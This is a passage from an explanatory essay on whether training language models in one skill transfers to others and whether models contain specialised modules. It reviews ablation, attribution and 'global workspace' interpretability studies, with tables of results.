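If developers can pay to train each skill separately, it matters whether training one also improves others. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports such an improvement in a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, trained on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and web research. The tasks taught nothing about how to fix code, but the model improved on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changing real software. The researchers hypothesize that it improved because any long task requires the same habits, such as choosing the next goal, keeping track of what has changed, and checking whether an action worked.

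Such transfer would also help explain Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component, in which office tasks and computer use had the largest weights. If the transfer extends from software to office work, Anthropic's emphasis on long programming tasks could have improved both without separate training for each. The shared habits would then be a group factor with a known cause.

Training on the skill itself remains the more dependable method. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks built by experts. Scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, by between 4.7 and 20 points. The largest gain is the least certain, because the model completed only 20 tasks on that benchmark, five of them successfully, compared with one before training. The model had not trained on these benchmarks, and four of them came out after the researchers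 had collected the training data, so it had learned more than the answers to particular questions. But all six benchmarks test programming, so the results don't show whether other skills improved.

Cheng and colleagues' final models, called Guru, show how narrow the gains from training can be. The team trained them on all six fields together and compared them with Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose developers started from the same Qwen models but concentrated on mathematics. Some test questions were of the same types as Guru's training problems or came from the same collections, while others covered the same fields but came from other sources.

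| Test | Source in Guru's training? | Open-Reasoner-Zero, 7 billion | Guru, 7 billion | Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32 billion | Guru, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiTab (tables) | Yes | 54.1 | 74.2 | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | Yes | 38.1 | 44.9 | 52.8 | 55.3 |
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | Yes | 1.0 | 39.4 | 0.5 | 45.2 |
| CodeI/O (simulation) | Yes | 5.1 | 15.6 | 3.8 | 12.6 |
| FinQA (tables) | No | 37.6 | 34.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
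| CRUXEval, inputs (simulation) | No | 69.4 | 61.7 | 71.1 | 80.6 |
| CRUXEval, outputs (simulation) | No | 65.9 | 71.3 | 82.4 | 88.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter Guru model leads by an average of 19 points on the four tests whose sources it trained on and trails by 2 points on the other three. Much of its gain from practising with tables was apparently skill with particular sets of tables. Different teams trained the two models, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that practising mathematics strengthens a single reasoning ability used for every purpose.

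These results favour Epoch's "contingent" view, on which developers pay for many separate abilities, over its "deep" view. They support only a weaker version of it, because chat practice improved mathematics and office work improved programming. Transfer is most common when a model already has a skill but uses it unreliably, or when two tasks require the same working habits. New or unusual skills mostly need their own data.

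Training in one skill might improve others more in larger models. With 32 billion parameters, Guru still led by an average of 19 points on the tests with familiar sources, but it also led by 6 points on the others. Hu and colleagues found the opposite tendency when they compared small and large versions of public models. The gains from training increased more with size in the subjects it covered than in other subjects. Few outside researchers can afford such experiments on models as large as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and the developers of those models have not published equivalent results.

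## Whether language models contain separate modules, 2023 to 2026

Experiments can show that training a model on one skill changes its performance on another, but not whether the two skills use the same parts of the network. To find that out, researchers look inside models and disable components. They have found specialised parts, most clearly for grammar, as well as parts that many tasks share. How separate the skills appear depends heavily on which components the researchers examine and how many they disable.

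### How to look for a module

The method comes from neuropsychology. Researchers find the units (the individual numbers that a network computes in its layers) that matter most for one kind of task. They then switch those units off (ablation) and measure which scores fall. They can restore the network and try again, whereas neuropsychologists have to wait for patients with informative injuries.

The best evidence for separate modules would be a double dissociation. For example, switching off one set of units might lower mainly grammar scores, while switching off another lowers mainly arithmetic scores. Researchers also switch off random units as a control, since any damage might lower the scores. Even a double dissociation shows only that parts of the network are specialised, not that they are sealed off from the rest like Fodor's modules.

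### Formal and functional competence

Much of this work builds on the distinction between formal and functional competence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023). Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as the rule that makes "the keys are" right and "the keys is" wrong. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which also takes reasoning and knowledge. The two depend on different mechanisms in the human brain.

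Mahowald and colleagues judged language models surprisingly good at formal competence but unreliable at functional competence, where they often needed specialised fine-tuning or help from external programs. GPT-3 fits this description, since its news articles passed for human work but it got about a fifth of three-digit additions wrong.

The second half of that judgment is now out of date, at least in mathematics, where the best reasoning models solve most Olympiad-level problems in some collections. But developers achieved this largely through specialised further training, which Mahowald and colleagues had said was often necessary. The distinction also helps explain why, in the factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues, instruction-tuned models tended to reason better but predict ordinary text worse.

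Mahowald and colleagues also suggested that, to use language as people do, a model might need separate mechanisms for formal competence. Test scores can't show whether a model has these mechanisms, because a single mechanism could be good at grammar and bad at logic.

### Units that respond to language

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) copied the procedure neuroscientists use to find language areas in the human brain. They gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 lists of invented words, then picked out the 1% of units that responded most selectively to the sentences. They switched these units off in ten models, including the two largest versions of GPT-2.

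Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" when its language units were switched off, but still finished the sentence correctly when the same number of random units were switched off. Across three sets of language tests, switching off one unit in 800 lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations when the units were language units and by 0.1 when they were chosen at random.

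These units are specialised, but they don't behave like the human language network. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them can't understand its input and therefore fails at any task it receives in words. By contrast, the men Varley studied could still do subtraction despite a severe loss of grammar.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units specialised for reasoning and social inference, with less success. For reasoning, they compared the models' activity on hard and easy sums. For social inference, they compared activity on stories about people with false beliefs and stories about out-of-date photographs, which also misrepresent the world but involve nobody's beliefs. Only three of the ten models showed specialisation for reasoning, and only four for social inference.

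*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by two of the same researchers and others, had more discouraging results. It tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. Switching off the supposed reasoning or social units hurt performance no more than switching off random ones. On competition mathematics, switching off the least active units hurt performance most. Switching off the units that responded to hard sums even hurt performance on social questions more than switching off the "social" units did.

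These results are evidence against the search method at least as much as against modules, because a unit can be very active during a task without affecting the answer. Jamaa and colleagues also suspect that the test material was too narrow, since the social comparison used only ten stories of each kind.

### Finding neurons by their effect on the answer

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose units by their influence on the answer instead of their activity. They used 46 tasks in four fields: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each question came in two versions with different answers. "The keys on the table" needs "are", for example, while "The key on the table" needs "is". Each neuron in the network's feed-forward layers, which process the information at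 one position in the text at a time, then got a score:

score = (activity on original − activity on alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activity. If a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.5, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A neuron with the same activities but a gradient of zero scores zero, because it responds differently to the two words but doesn't affect the verb.

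For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons. They then gave the model a different task and replaced the activity of those neurons with what it would have been on the alternative version of the question. These are the average losses of accuracy across six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters:

| Field in which the neurons mattered | Loss on other tasks in that field (points) | Loss in other fields (points) |
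|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Three of the differences were statistically significant, but the one for social reasoning was not. In one example, a model answered a question about an old rubber band. Without its language neurons, it made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When it was missing its physical reasoning neurons instead, it got the physics wrong but still wrote grammatically.

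The researchers also checked whether the tasks grouped together only because tasks in one field use similar words. A computer sorted the tasks into four groups by the neurons they shared, and the groups matched the four fields with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Sorting by the wording of the questions scored 0.39 at best. The check did not cover the answers. Most arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, so some of the neurons they share may help to produce numbers rather than to calculate.

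The size of the losses also depends on the method. Replacing the neurons' activity with activity from the alternative question pushes the model towards a wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to their average activity in one of the six models, accuracy on tasks in the same field fell by only 2 to 8 points. That model could mostly do the tasks without the information in these neurons.

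### How sharp are the boundaries?

The choice of a 0.1% cut-off also matters. This table shows the results with other cut-offs. Overlap is the number of neurons that two tasks share, as a percentage of all those selected for either task. The overlaps are averages across the six models, and the losses are from one of them, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons selected | Overlap, same field | Overlap, different fields | Loss, same field (points) | Loss, different fields (points) |
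|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Switching off one task's neurons does 13 times as much damage within the field as outside it with the strictest cut-off, and 2.6 times as much with the loosest. So the most influential neurons are quite specialised, but many of the others contribute to several fields.

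Even the top 0.1% of neurons are not fully separate. The sets for tasks in different fields overlap by 3.0%, some 60 times the roughly 0.05% expected for two random sets of that size. This may be partly because the important neurons for all the reasoning tasks lie in the same layers.

Han and colleagues conclude that the models' organisation mirrors the human brain's, with formal reasoning as the counterpart of the multiple-demand network. In people, that network responds to difficult tasks of many kinds and predicts fluid intelligence. But the models' formal reasoning neurons hardly affected physical or social reasoning, so they look more like a specialised module than like the multiple-demand network.

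### Comparing GPT-2 with larger models

Han and colleagues also ran the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on all 46 tasks. It got 77% of the language questions right, close to the large models' 83%. On the three kinds of reasoning, it got between 3% and 9% right, while the large models averaged between 77% and 85%. Guessing would give 25%, because a model had to answer both versions of a question correctly. GPT-2 scored below that because it usually chose the same answer for both versions, and the correct answer was different in each.

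The smallest GPT-2 would therefore rank near models a thousand times its size on a scale based on grammar, but at the bottom of one based on these reasoning tasks. GPT-3 had little room to improve on GPT-2 in basic grammar, so most of its gains had to be in other abilities.

GPT-2's important neurons separated language from everything else, but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Han and colleagues infer that a model develops specialised neurons for a field only if it can do the tasks. That is plausible, but the comparison is rough. Many questions included instructions, such as to reply with only the chosen statement, and the larger models had learned to follow instructions while GPT-2 had not. GPT-2 is also so small that 0.1% of its neurons is only about 37, compared with at least 1,311 in the other models, which makes overlaps between its sets of neurons unreliable.

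Among the six larger models, size made no obvious difference to the separation, which was clearest in a model with 32 billion parameters, not in the largest. OpenAI never released GPT-3's parameters, so nobody outside the company can run the same tests on it. It is therefore unknown whether the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 also separated the kinds of reasoning.

### Parts that several tasks share

Besides the neurons that Han and colleagues studied, models have attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the heads that a medium-sized GPT-2 uses for two tasks. In one, the model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one of them.

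About 78% of the important attention heads were the same in the two tasks. Both involve picking one item from the text and ignoring the others, so a single procedure can serve for both. The result shows that a network can reuse a procedure for quite different subjects, but two tasks are a very small sample, and these two were chosen because they seemed to need similar processes. Attention heads may also be generally less specialised than the neurons in feed-forward layers.

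Some sharing between tasks stays within one field. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that switching off units for reasoning about other people's beliefs in 20 models generally also made the models worse at pragmatics, or working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Such sharing would produce a group factor for social skills rather than a general factor.

### A workspace for many operations

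The most ambitious claim about shared machinery comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), an Anthropic study of several Claude models. The idea of a global workspace comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processors work in parallel, but a small amount of information enters a common workspace that all of them can use.

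As a language model processes text, each layer reads from and adds to a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which words the stream in a middle layer was making the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. Leaving out a rescaling step, their method gives each word a score from

W × J × h

Here h is the stream in the middle layer. J describes how small changes in h affect the stream in the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts, and W is the table the model uses to turn the final stream into scores for words. Averaging picks out information that the model could put into words in many contexts.

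When a Claude model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the method detects "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

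Gurnee and colleagues tested whether different operations use the same pattern by replacing the model's pattern for "France" with its pattern for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The same replacement changed all three answers to the correct ones for China. But across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 replacements worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the replacements' strength. Replacements worked best for countries and badly for numbers, which the model may handle elsewhere or represent in a form the method misses.

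Other tasks did not depend on the workspace, even when it contained relevant information. When the model was asked to name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish after the same replacement.

In a broader test, the researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's ten strongest workspace patterns at each position and gave it fourteen tasks. The model could still judge grammar, classify sentiment and answer MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Its performance fell below Haiku 4.5's on analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets, and on questions that required an unstated intermediate step. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate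 results that the workspace normally would.

Difficulty alone can't explain these results, since translation is easy for such a model and many MMLU questions are not. The form of the answer might explain some of the difference. The tasks the model could still do mostly require choosing an option or copying a phrase, while the others require producing something new. The method finds patterns linked to words the model might produce. The researchers reduced this problem by leaving in place the patterns linked to the ten words the model was most likely to produce next.

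The workspace is the closest thing in these studies to a general-purpose component, but it stores information and doesn't do all the reasoning. It is like a whiteboard shared by an engineer and a translator, which helps both without making either good at the other's job. The specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found could read from and write to such a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that the processes outside the workspace are separate modules.

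### Does a modular brain predict a modular network?

Han and colleagues make the best case for drawing conclusions about networks from brains. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, which suggests that wings are a good way to fly. Similarly, if brains and language models both develop specialised parts, specialisation may be a good way to do many kinds of tasks.

They also propose a reason, which is that calculations could interfere with one another if they used the same neurons. Someone predicting the end of a detective novel, for example, may have to consider motives, alibis and the path of a bullet all at once. Training one skill can also damage another that uses the same parameters.

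Before anyone had looked inside language models, the human brain was only weak evidence that they would develop specialised parts. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and it saves some of that by activating only a few neurons for each task. Training a language model normally includes no penalty for active neurons. Evolution also had millions of years to shape the brain's regions, while most language models start as uniform layers of random numbers. The claim that specialisation arises without those pressures therefore rests on experiments on the models.

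The two cases are also less independent than birds and bats. Language models learn from text written by people, who may write about physics, feelings and arithmetic in ways that reflect how their minds divide up the world. The researchers also chose the four fields based on what was known about the brain. Other divisions, such as one between remembering facts and following procedures, might fit the neurons as well or better.

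Even if the inference is correct, it does not show that skills are fully separate. If they were, training in one could never improve another, but in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training on chat improved performance in mathematics. Either the neurons that chat and mathematics share matter for both skills, or the training improved some other component that both use.

### Modules and the general factor

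Modules inside each model are compatible with a general factor across models, as they are in people, but they make it less likely that a single reasoning mechanism explains that factor. If one mechanism produced the scores in every field, switching off the neurons most important for logic should have seriously damaged physical and social reasoning too, and it did not. If the models do have separate modules, the common cause would have to be something that improves many of them at once, such as size or better training data. Developers could also strengthen one module more than the others, which would fit the uneven profiles of recent models.

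A defender of general ability can cite the workspace and the reused attention heads. If some models are better than others at holding and passing on intermediate results, they should do better at many kinds of reasoning, even if each kind has its own neurons. That would be a common cause in a fairly strong sense, though it would affect grammar and simple recall less. To test this, researchers would have to measure how well the workspace functions in many models of similar size, then see whether that measure predicts the models' scores across unrelated fields. In the experiments on Claude, researchers instead disrupted the workspace of one model at a time and observed the effects.
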